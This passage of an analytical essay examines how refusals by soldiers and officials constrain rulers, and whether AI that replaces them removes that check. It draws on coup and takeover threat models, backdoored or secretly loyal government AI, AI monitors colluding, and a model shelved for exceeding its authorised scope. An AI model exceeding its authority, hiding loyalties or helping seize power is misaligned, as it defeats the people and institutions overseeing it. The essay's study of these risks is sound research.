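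The Assembly's legal power to end martial law and the soldiers' reluctance each depended on the other. The members could vote only because nobody had cleared the chamber. But without the legal power, they could have met only to protest, and soldiers who disliked their orders would have had no clear moment at which to stop. The vote gave them that moment, much as a clear limit on the ruler helps the two groups in Weingast's game. Lee said he withdrew his troops after the vote, before Yoon had announced anything.

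Yoon did not end martial law until 04:30, nearly three and a half hours after the vote. A military officer who overheard his calls testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying even if the motion passed and had said he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*.

The steps that followed also needed both a legal rule and people who would go along with it.

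| Step | What the rules provided | Who still had to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Ending martial law | 151 members could demand it | Soldiers and police, by not clearing the chamber |
| Suspending Yoon | 200 members could impeach him | Officials, by taking orders from the prime minister |
| Removing him | Six constitutional judges could confirm the impeachment | The army and civil service, by treating him as a private citizen |
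| Arresting him | A judge could issue a warrant | Yoon's guards, by letting investigators in |

The first impeachment vote failed on 7 December, when most of Yoon's party boycotted it and only 195 members took part. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment* reports that 12 of the 204 were members of his own party, and the motion would have failed without them. All eight serving judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him on 4 April 2025.

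Yoon's guards obeyed him at first. On 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and other security personnel turned away investigators who had a warrant for his arrest. On 15 January the investigators returned with far more police and took Yoon into custody, and most of the guards did not resist. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports a final seven-year sentence for offences that included using the guards to resist arrest.

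In February 2026, a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and an appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In December 2026, an appeals court also sentenced him to 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

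Courts also punished people who had obeyed him. Five former commanders, including Lee, received between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). But in October a court acquitted two former generals and six other officers because prosecutors had not proved that they meant to undermine the constitution, as UA.News' *Seoul court acquits two former generals in martial law case* reports. In another crisis, a South Korean officer who understands that an order is unlawful will have good reason to fear obeying it. An AI system would have no prison sentence to fear, so the law could deter only the people who direct it.

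### The tax officials and Nixon's list

Thousands of soldiers and police were involved in South Korea, but two people were enough to stop one of President Richard Nixon's orders. In May 1971 Nixon said on tape that he wanted a ruthless head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who would do as he was told and go after the president's enemies, not his friends. Nixon appointed Johnnie Walters to the job.

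In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of several hundred staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's election opponent. Dean wanted the IRS to investigate them. Walters took the list to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and gave it to a congressional committee the following year. The committee's staff found no evidence that the IRS had acted on it.

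Nixon could have dismissed both men, and he complained angrily about Shultz on tape that month. But firing them shortly before an election might have exposed the list. He also could not be sure that their successors would behave differently, because his search for an obedient official had already failed once.

Other parts of the IRS were more willing. From 1969 to 1973 a special unit kept files on more than 11,000 people and organisations, many of them because of their politics. Not everyone in the agency would have refused the order, but Walters and Shultz were able to stop it because it had to pass through them.

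### When soldiers refuse to stop a protest

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They also estimated that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This must refer to odds, because a chance can't exceed 100 per cent. For example, multiplying the odds by 46 would raise a 20 per cent chance of success, or odds of one to four, to 92 per cent.

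The effect of defections is probably smaller than a comparison of campaigns with and without them suggests. The two groups differed in many other ways, which is the problem Przeworski warned about in comparing institutions. Soldiers are more likely to desert a government that is already losing, and a very large crowd may both persuade them to defect and frighten the government into giving way.

Past protests show why it matters whether a ruler can find substitutes for soldiers who refuse orders. In 2011 the armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined to crush mass protests, and both presidents fell within weeks. Bahrain's monarchy survived protests that year. Its security forces were largely Sunni Muslims, some recruited abroad, with few ties to the mostly Shia protesters, and Saudi Arabia also sent troops. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters.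 The government imprisoned him, and his army went in under other officers.

### The case that AI removes this check

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens influence a state deliberately when they vote, but also without trying, because it relies on their work and taxes. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it. Governments have seized property and murdered their own people, but those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on people.

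Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on profits. If half the workforce strikes, the state loses 40% of its revenue, leaving aside any fall in profits. If AI later does most of the work and wage taxes supply only 10% of revenue, the state loses 5% when half the workforce strikes. The government then has much less reason to care whether people strike, even though their right to do so has not changed.

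Kulveit and colleagues argue that reliance on people can shrink one decision at a time without anyone wanting power, because firms and governments that keep people in jobs that AI does better fall behind those that don't. They also expect companies that profit from the change to use their money to influence governments and public opinion in its favour.

States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth tended to go with more authoritarian government. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that inertia can preserve a democracy after the state stops depending so heavily on taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to serve as police officers, soldiers and civil servants, however, so it can't show what would happen if that need disappeared too.

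*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, considers leaders who do set out to seize power. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and have to earn and keep their loyalty. A leader who replaced these people with AI loyal only to her would not need to persuade anyone. She could break a strike by having AI do the strikers' work. She could also later replace the supporters who had helped her, which would remove the restraint Myerson described, that a leader's followers can desert together.

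Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI to be loyal to one leader by default, because others will press for systems that follow the law. They worry that a leader may push hard for obedience, or that developers may not make clear whether a system should follow the law or the leader when the two conflict. Officials face the same conflict when a president breaks the constitution, but each official decides separately, while a developer may decide for every copy of a system. Their argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts and can also do physical work, which they acknowledge was far beyond what existed when they wrote.

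The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) thinks much weaker AI would be enough to change the American presidency, and in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* he describes five ways this could happen. A constant threat of AI-enabled attacks could give presidents a lasting reason to use emergency powers. Automated surveillance could let them enforce every law against everyone, whereas prosecutors now have to choose their cases. Government messages tailored to each citizen could drown out critics. Secret military systems could act before Congress or a court knew. Finally, a president could control decisions throughout the executive branch by having AI check officials' work against a model of his preferences.

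Only the last of these deals directly with officials who stall. The federal government has almost three million civilian employees, who can delay an instruction, misread it or not know about it. In Rozenshtein's view, the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional".

AI could weaken this constraint without replacing any officials, because it could catch those who quietly resist. Suppose an official's job is worth 100 to her, and she would accept an average loss of up to 10 to avoid carrying out an unlawful order. If her superiors have a 5 per cent chance of noticing that she is stalling, and would fire her for it, her average loss from stalling is 5, so she stalls. If AI reads every memo and raises the chance to 80 per cent, her average loss rises to 80, so she obeys or resigns. Open refusal is no riskier than before, but most people who resist an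 order prefer to do it quietly.

Rozenshtein mentions an early attempt at such monitoring. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, asked federal employees what they had accomplished each week and used an AI model to assess the replies. Rozenshtein later told the law professor Jack Goldsmith that he didn't know how far the effort had got.

Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that AI will learn a president's wishes reliably within three to five years, especially if the president keeps changing his mind. Rozenshtein replies that AI only has to reflect those wishes better than the present system does, mainly in the many minor decisions that nobody close to the president has time to watch. He accepts that the government would probably still need people, if only because courts will want a human to represent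 it. He would settle for the claim that AI makes the president 10 per cent more powerful, which he thinks would matter a great deal to lawyers.

### Reasons to expect that people will still be needed

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) responds to Rozenshtein that the more important change will be in the Oval Office, where he expects presidents to consult a single model that gathers information from the whole government. He thinks this will increase their power more than spreading their opinions through the agencies will. He also thinks the law would limit presidents, who could not use the model to search Americans' data unlawfully, might have to preserve its records, and may not be allowed to let it make decisions that the Constitution assigns to them.

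DiNapoli's article does little to answer the worry about refusal, because he does not argue that officials would remain a check, but it does raise the question of how much advisers restrain a president. Yoon told 11 members of his cabinet about martial law shortly before declaring it, and they did not stop him. Several testified that he had informed them of a decision rather than asked for their views. An AI adviser might make misjudgments like Yoon's more common, since DiNapoli warns that a model that flatters the president could become an echo chamber. A president who wrongly believed that the army would obey her could attempt a takeover that fails.

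The need for physical work is a stronger reason to doubt that AI can replace these people. In late 2026 AI agents mostly operate computers, while Yoon's plan required people to block gates and carry struggling legislators out of a building. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but acknowledges in the same passage that matching people at every physical task will take significant progress.

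Machines also need people to look after them. About 15 years ago, the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Advanced AI needs chips, electricity, data centres and engineers, and any of the people who provide these could refuse. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project that then analysed drone footage, and Google later let the contract expire.

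The employees' protest did not stop Maven, because other companies took over the work. Other companies also took over Anthropic's work after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Makers of advanced chips might be harder to replace.

AI may also fail to do what its owner wants. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). A cautious ruler might hesitate to arm such a system or let it run a ministry.

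An unreliable system is a poor substitute for an official who refuses an unlawful order. A model that exceeds its authority may ignore lawful orders and carry out unlawful ones. If 1,000 machines each failed at random one time in ten, about 900 would still carry out the order, whereas if 100 of 1,000 soldiers refused, others might see them and join in, as in Granovetter's model. Copies of one AI model could all fail together, which would give a ruler more reason to worry, but only if she knew about the risk. Davidson and his co-authors point out that leaders might attempt a coup with AI that only appears loyal.

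### How far AI has replaced people so far

US agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 11 agencies had listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These counts date from before agents could work unattended for hours. They are also a weak measure of dependence on staff, because a chatbot that helps write emails and a system that decides claims each count as one use.

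Military examples show how much labor AI can save, but all of them still involve people. Rozenshtein reports that with Maven, 20 people can do work that once required 2,000. He also mentions an AI-controlled F-16 that fought practice battles against human pilots, with safety pilots on board in case something went wrong. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, but people steered the machines from a distance and could have refused.

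AI companies have moved faster in their own research. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so an outside count might differ.

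OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

These companies have a lot of computing power, staff who understand AI, and work that is largely coding, so other organisations will probably take longer. Even at these companies, staff can still have influence when AI writes most of the code. If engineers at Anthropic objected to an order, the company would still need people to supervise Claude and to lead the other three-quarters of the work. An owner who wanted to ignore their objections would have to replace them in those roles too.

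### The posts where refusal matters

A ruler does not have to replace everyone. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through five offices, and any of them can stop it. Four would each refuse 5 per cent of the time, and the fifth, the legal office, would refuse 80 per cent of the time.

| Offices that AI replaces | Share of offices | Chance that the order is carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16% |
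| The four others | 80% | 20% |
| The legal office | 20% | 81% |

Replacing four-fifths of the offices hardly affects the result, while replacing one makes the order five times as likely to succeed. Average automation figures, such as the share of tasks or employees that AI has replaced, would not show this.

People who can stop an order often do clerical work, which may be easier to automate than carrying the order out. Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters by withholding a flight approval. Software that approved every military flight would have let them through at 22:46, before most members had reached the Assembly. The seven military lawyers gave legal advice, which AI can already draft. Walters controlled whether a list of names reached tax investigators. If the White House had controlled software that chose whom to investigate, it would not have needed to ask him, and the staff who received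 the cases might not have known that politics was involved.

But getting past these people would not always have been enough. Even with the extra 40 minutes, Yoon's soldiers would have had to drag members away, which they showed little willingness to do. His plan depended on hundreds of people in the same building, and no AI in 2024 could have replaced them.

Shrinking a large group can matter almost as much as replacing it. If 5 per cent of a military staff would expose an unlawful order, a staff of 2,000 would include about 100 such people. If AI let 20 people do the same work, and their commander chose them at random, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none of them would expose the order. A commander who chose them for loyalty could raise that chance much further.

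A few people can also put strong pressure on a government that cannot quickly replace them. The US government shut down for 35 days in the winter of 2018–19 because Congress and President Trump could not agree on a budget. On the last day, officials briefly stopped flights into New York's LaGuardia Airport after about ten air traffic controllers had stayed home from two centres. Trump agreed to reopen the government that afternoon. The controllers had gone without pay for a month and were not refusing an unlawful order.

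A private owner depends on employees rather than soldiers, and some of them see things he would like to hide. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of the cases to light, more than either the companies' auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. An owner who used AI to do his accounts and run his laboratories would have fewer such witnesses, but he would still face auditors, journalists, competitors, customers and other outsiders, who uncovered most of the remaining cases.

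### Observations that would settle the dispute

Researchers could learn more from testing particular posts than from counting uses of AI. An army or a tax agency could send a simulated order, plainly unlawful but otherwise routine, through some offices with their usual staff and others where AI did part of the work, then record how far the order went and who stopped it. If orders got further only where AI had replaced the people with authority to object, this would show that which posts were automated mattered more than the total amount of automation. People who suspected an exercise might behave better than usual, so the test would work best if the simulated order arrived among many genuine ones.

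Strikes and shutdowns can show whether a government still needs its staff. If a ministry that used AI extensively kept paying benefits and collecting taxes for two months while most of its employees stayed at home, their refusal to work would do much less to restrain the government. If these services failed within a week because nobody could fix errors or handle unusual cases, sceptics would have a good argument that AI, at least of that generation, could not replace the staff.

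Rozenshtein's claim about presidential control is easier to test than claims about coups. If an administration introduced AI review of officials' decisions in some randomly chosen offices a year before the rest, researchers could compare how long the two groups take to carry out instructions, how often officials object, and how many objections succeed. If the offices with AI review carried out instructions faster but their officials objected just as often and as successfully, AI would have made the government more efficient without weakening officials' check on the president. If objections disappeared, researchers would have to interview former officials to learn whether they had agreed with the instructions or had become afraid to object.

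Kulveit and colleagues' argument will take much longer to settle. They report that about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI sharply reduced that share, they would expect governments to pay less attention to what citizens want, even if nobody tried to seize power. Their prediction would be wrong if citizens kept their influence for decades after the state had stopped relying on their work.

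For private owners, the best evidence would be legal violations that come to light later. Researchers could compare companies that replaced most of their staff with similar ones that did not, and measure how long each violation stayed hidden and who reported it. If violations stayed hidden longer at the automated companies, the loss of employees would have made the law less able to restrain owners, even if regulators kept all their powers.

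## Whether a rule can bind someone who needs nobody's cooperation

If AI did all the work of a ruler's officials and soldiers, she would no longer have to worry about them refusing her orders. She would obey a law only if breaking it harmed her in some other way, if she cared about the people it protected, or if her AI systems would not help her break it. Some economists and legal scholars think that, for reasons like these, law could keep protecting people who have lost all their other influence.

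### Hanson's retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson expects that once robots are far more capable than humans, humans will be like people choosing a country to retire to. Such retirees would have few skills to sell, so they would look for cheap goods and for neighbours who respected property, and would care much less about the neighbours' other values. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people could live comfortably on what they own. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts.

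In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why the strong might respect the property of the weak. Working people could rob today's retirees, but they would have to organise the robbery, and everyone would then wonder which group might be next. Retirees also have friends and business partners who would object.

Suppose five owners of AI each have 19 per cent of a country's wealth and everyone else has the remaining 5 per cent. If the owners seized that 5 per cent and split it equally, each would gain 1 percentage point. But suppose the seizure also gave each owner a 6 per cent chance of the other four later turning on him and taking everything. He would then expect to lose 1.14 points of his original 19, which is more than he would gain, so he would do better not to seize it. A single owner with all 95 per cent would gain 5 points and have nobody to fear.

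Hanson's argument therefore works best when several powerful people need the law to protect them from one another. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that law protects the weak only while those who hold most of the power stay committed to enforcing it. It also raises the possibility that this commitment depends on human traits such as empathy and conformism. This is a serious reason to doubt that robots would stay committed, but a weaker reason to doubt that a human controller would, since a human may well have those traits.

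The strong can also uphold a law among themselves while excluding the weak from its protection. Before the Civil War, Southern courts reliably enforced contracts between slaveholders, including contracts for the sale of people. Hanson proposes to prevent this by keeping the two sides living, working and trading together, so that nobody can attack one group without hurting many others. A controller who replaces employees and suppliers with AI removes these ties.

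### Repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade can keep the peace between humans and AI systems that have goals of their own. The law now treats AI as property, so a company can switch off any system whose goals it dislikes. A capable system that expected this would have reason to attack first, and so would the humans. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Both sides could then profit from trade, which an attack would end.

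Suppose the stronger side could gain 100 by seizing what the weaker side owns, while trade brings it 8 a year. If it values each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's, trading forever is worth about 160, so it should keep trading. If AI cuts the yearly gain from trade to 4, trading forever is worth only about 80, and the stronger side would gain more by seizing.

Salib and Goldstein think these gains could last even if AI became better than people at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays Betty $300 to do it, though Betty takes an hour, because doing it herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But if electricity were scarce, keeping people alive would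 use electricity the system needed, and it might do better to let them starve. Salib and Goldstein also accept that cooperation would break down with an AI that had nothing to gain or fear from people.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence. For instance, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. But in these cases each side had something the other wanted and could fight back, so the evidence doesn't show what happens when one side needs nothing from the other.

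One of their own historical examples also shows that lost trade may fail to restrain whoever does the harm. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover their loans when a debtor went to prison. Portugal lost much of its commerce, but the Inquisition kept the property and used it to find more victims.

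Human controllers already have the rights that Salib and Goldstein want for AI, so only the second half of the argument applies to these controllers. A controller has reason to respect other people's property as long as she gains more from trading with them than from taking it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A law could also work through the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it worked for, but only within the law. Older proposals would have translated a few rules into computer code, but present AI systems can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language.

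Building AI systems to refuse unlawful orders is the most direct way to make up for the loss of people who could refuse them. If a president ordered such systems to arrest legislators, they would decline, as some soldiers might have done. She could run the government lawfully without anyone's cooperation, but she would have to change or replace the systems before using them to break the law.

### Mohseni's bargaining model

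In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, Mohseni argues that trade and law will not protect people for long unless the stronger party cares about them. Mohseni used Claude to help with the mathematics and the writing, and reports that he reviewed the proofs independently.

In his model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. AI is the stronger party, and three quantities determine whether it could accept a division that leaves humans better off than before AI existed:

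- θ is the stronger party's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce without the weaker party's help.
- γ is the cost that the weaker party can impose if the two sides fail to agree, as a fraction of the stronger party's full output.
- x_h is the share of resources that the weaker party needs to be no worse off than before.

Humans who receive a share x of resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had everything, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. The share that gives them the same payoff at any other s is x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive, humans need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before.

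Suppose the stronger party can produce 100 with all the resources and the weaker party's help. If it gives up a quarter of the resources, it produces 75. If θ is 0.9, it could produce 90 alone, so a stronger party that cared only about its own output would refuse to share. It would accept if a breakdown cost it more than 15, because it would then end up with less than 75. In general, a stronger party that does not care about the weaker one will agree to leave it better off than before only if

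x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Here dependence provides 0.1 (1 − 0.9) of the 0.25 the weaker party needs, so γ has to exceed 0.15. The table shows how the required γ changes with productivity and independence.

| s | Share needed (x_h) | γ needed if θ = 0.9 | γ needed if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | more than 0.40 | more than 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | more than 0.15 | more than 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | more than 0 | more than 0.10 |
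| 20 | 0.05 | none | more than 0.05 |

Economic growth helps the weaker party, which can then live as well as before on a smaller share. But giving up even a tiny share is a pure loss to a stronger party that is fully independent and indifferent to others, so some threat is always necessary when θ is 1.

A fixed threat also becomes less effective as the stronger party grows. A strike that destroys 20 units of output gives a γ of 0.2 when full output is 100, which is enough in the example. When full output reaches 1,000, the same strike gives a γ of 0.02, and the weaker party has to threaten to destroy more than 150 units.

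Meeting the condition only makes a good agreement possible. If a breakdown would leave humans with half their pre-AI payoff, a stronger party with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them barely more than that half, and they would do better to accept. Such an offer takes about 9.5 per cent of the resources when s is 4. In a computer search of 16,384 combinations of assumptions, Mohseni found that a mutually beneficial share existed in 62 per cent of cases, but the two sides agreed on one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

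### When the stronger party is a person

Mohseni extends the argument to AI that remains a tool. The stronger party is then whoever controls the AI, and the question becomes how much they care about everyone else. The extension is brief, and human controllers differ from the AI in his model in ways that affect the result.

A person can lose her freedom or her life, and this threat doesn't shrink as her AI produces more. In the earlier example, she keeps 75 by sharing and 90 by refusing. If refusing brings a chance q that her opponents will remove her from power and leave her with nothing, she expects 90(1 − q) from refusing, so she should share when q is greater than one-sixth. If her output is ten times as large, she compares 750 with 900(1 − q), and the threshold is still one-sixth. Her choice therefore depends on whether AI also makes her harder to remove. Mohseni assumes that the penalty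 others can impose falls relative to output, but for a person that requires better protection, not just more wealth.

People may also want less than the AI Mohseni has in mind. He calculates how much weight, from 0 to 1, the stronger party must give to the weaker party's payoff when it is fully independent and faces no threat. With s at 4, the weight must exceed 0.80 if the stronger party's full output is 10, and 0.975 if it is 100. He notes that the exact numbers depend on how one measures each side's payoff. The required weight rises towards 1 only if the stronger party always has a valuable use for more resources.

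In his computer search, the typical weight needed when humans were weakest was 0.98 if the value of the stronger party's goals grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it did not. An owner who mainly wants comfort and admiration may eventually have enough, but a ruler competing with other countries for military power may not.

Mohseni also agrees that people who lose nothing when bargaining fails would keep their old standard of living. A controller with no use for their land, energy or materials might leave them alone. But she could make them poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for electricity to run her data centres.

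Finally, he assumes that independence grows with AI's capability, though he acknowledges new tasks for people might keep appearing. If θ stopped rising at 0.7, dependence would supply 0.3, and humans who needed 0.25 would not have to threaten anyone.

### Suppliers who can be replaced

A controller who depends completely on other people may still have to give them very little if they compete to supply her. Suppose either of two groups of engineers could keep her data centres running. Each group had an income of 10 before AI and would have 4 if she did not hire it. If one asks for 9, the other can ask for 8, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 4. Both groups end up worse off than before, although she needs one of them. If the second group would have 6 without the work, the first can get almost 6, which is still less than 10.

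Mohseni uses this result to answer the argument from comparative advantage. Alice gains by hiring a tax accountant, but if a hundred accountants want the job, the one she hires cannot claim much of that gain. Similarly, Anthropic's refusal gave it little influence over the Pentagon because its rivals could take its place.

The result assumes identical suppliers who can each do all the work, compete on price and do not act together. Real suppliers often lack spare capacity, and switching between them takes time, as the Pentagon found. Suppliers can also form a union or a cartel, and Mohseni accepts that a coalition which jointly controls an essential input would keep its influence. A law can create such a coalition. If it requires every chip maker to stop supplying a company that breaks safety rules, the company cannot escape by switching to another chip maker, as long as someone punishes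 any that keep supplying it.

### Who enforces the law

Mohseni answers the claim that law will protect people by arguing that someone has to enforce it. If the enforcer is an AI system, people depend on what that system cares about. If the law is built into the controller's own AI, it is a restraint only because somebody designed the system to care about the law. In either case, he concludes, "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer".

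He is right that a legal text cannot restrain anyone without an enforcer, but trusting enforcers can be easier than trusting the owner. A judge who decides whether an owner has broken the law usually gains nothing from the violation, whereas the owner may gain billions. A society may be able to find a thousand reasonably honest judges and auditors even if it cannot find one owner whom it could safely trust with unlimited power. Several enforcers can also watch one another, so no single one has to be wholly trustworthy.

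The enforcers still need some way to penalize a violator. A court that orders a fully automated company to close needs someone to cut its power or freeze its accounts. If the company can defeat the police and generate its own electricity, honest judges will not help. In Mohseni's terms, honesty affects how the enforcers use γ but doesn't give them any.

Another of his results shows why independent enforcers matter. Suppose some AI systems leave a quarter of their resources to humans while others keep everything, and systems spread faster the more they keep. If monitors remove half the resources of each selfish system they catch, they have to catch more than half of the selfish systems to stop that kind from taking over.

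Suppose the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch, selfish monitors never report anyone, and the detection rate would be 90 per cent if all the monitors were honest. Once more than 44 per cent of the population is selfish, the detection rate falls below 50 per cent and the rest of the population becomes selfish too. An industry that supplied its own auditors might have a similar tipping point, though people, unlike the systems in this model, do not multiply in proportion to what they keep.

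### Who controls the law inside government AI

A law-following AI in government needs someone to decide what the law requires, someone to check that the system follows it, and a procedure for changing the system. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and the legal scholar Christoph Winter raise these problems, mostly as open research questions, in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which Lawfare published in May 2026.

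Congress could set the requirements as a condition of paying for the systems, but in practice the president's lawyers would interpret many of those requirements. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that executive agencies normally follow, and the article warns that biased opinions could approve harmful uses of AI. A system that had to accept those opinions would refuse only what the president's lawyers called illegal.

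A system that judged the law for itself would have to take sides when a president and a judge disagreed, as President Lincoln and Chief Justice Taney did over habeas corpus in 1861. The system could instead comply automatically with court orders, a possibility the article raises, and a court would then not need a marshal to carry out its ruling. But courts are often slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on President Yoon's declaration of martial law four months after he made it, so any AI systems he used would have had to decide that night without a ruling.

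Checking an AI system is harder than reading its instructions. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask how anyone could be confident that a system contains no "backdoor", a hidden feature that makes it behave lawlessly under certain conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes AI that appears to work normally but is secretly loyal to one person, and that could pass this loyalty on to the systems it helps to build. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office might look for such features, but the president can dismiss inspectors general, and O'Keefe and his co-authors cite a recent mass firing of them as one reason for concern.

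The power to alter a system matters most, because whoever holds it can cancel the other safeguards. The article discusses whether military AI should contain legal limits that commanders cannot easily override. A general who can switch off the limits in an emergency can escape them by declaring one. But if nobody can change the limits, an enemy who discovers a weakness can exploit it indefinitely.

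A constitutional amendment is public and needs many votes, but an administrator might remove a legal limit from a thousand AI systems with one software update. The public might never hear of it. Testers could check how firm the limits are by giving a team the same access as a president's staff, then recording how long the team takes to make a system carry out a plainly unlawful order and who notices.

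### Dividing the keys

Engineers can divide the power to alter or run a system by splitting a digital key, so that a computer accepts an instruction only if several people approve it. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, protects a master key this way. At each of its two secure sites, nobody can use the key unless at least three of seven outside volunteers take part. If changing the legal limits on government AI required similar approval, the key holders would be veto players in Tsebelis's sense.

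Suppose seven people hold keys, each would approve an unlawful request 30 per cent of the time, and each is available to approve a lawful one 95 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chances of approval are:

| Keys required | Unlawful request | Lawful request |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 5 of 7 | 3% | 99.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 70% |

Requiring five of the seven keys stops nearly all unlawful requests and hardly any lawful ones, and any three holders can block a request. But this calculation fails if a president appoints all seven holders or can threaten them together. Congress, the courts and the states could each choose some of the holders to make that harder.

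The keys also have to control something the ruler cannot get elsewhere. She could copy an AI model to other computers and remove the check, but she could not copy chips so easily. If the chips stopped working unless the key holders renewed a licence every month, the key holders would have a continuing veto, assuming engineers could make the lock secure. Without such a lock, soldiers who seized a data centre could use it immediately.

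A rule that requires people to cooperate can still leave the most powerful person unrestrained. Two American officers must turn keys together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, so neither can start a war alone. This rule doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell those machines to China. A few officials can therefore slow a foreign government's AI programme. Such export controls take effect slowly, because chips already in use keep running for years, and they work poorly against a government that can put pressure on the Netherlands.

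Whoever holds such a veto may use it for their own benefit. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of the population controls what AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else already needs a high degree of care from the AI when θ is 0.5. The gap comes from his assumptions that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose, but these are plausible for people who can be played off against one another.

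### Why early commitments are worth more

People who want legal limits or divided keys can most easily get them while a controller still needs their work. When s is 4, dependence supplies 0.5 if θ is 0.5, which is twice what the weaker party needs, but only 0.1 if θ is 0.9.

Suppose a company's employees can still stop its owner from automating their jobs. If they stop him, they get 10 and he gets 30. If they let him go ahead, the total will rise to 100, but they expect him to pay them only 4 once he no longer needs them. They stop him, although both sides would have gained if he had kept 80 and paid them 20. He may sincerely promise the 20, but they know he will be free to break the promise later. If he can bind himself now to paying the 20, they should let him go ahead. Mohseni proves a general version of this, using an older idea from research on war that a rising power cannot credibly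 promise to keep today's terms.

An owner's early promise means little if nothing will hold him to it later. He could instead give something up at once, such as by putting a fifth of the company's shares in a trust for the employees or giving independent people some of the keys to its data centres. The shares would help only while courts could protect the trust. The keys could help for longer, because they would preserve the employees' ability to harm the owner's interests. Mohseni warns that any such device has to bind a party that may later be clever enough to get around it.

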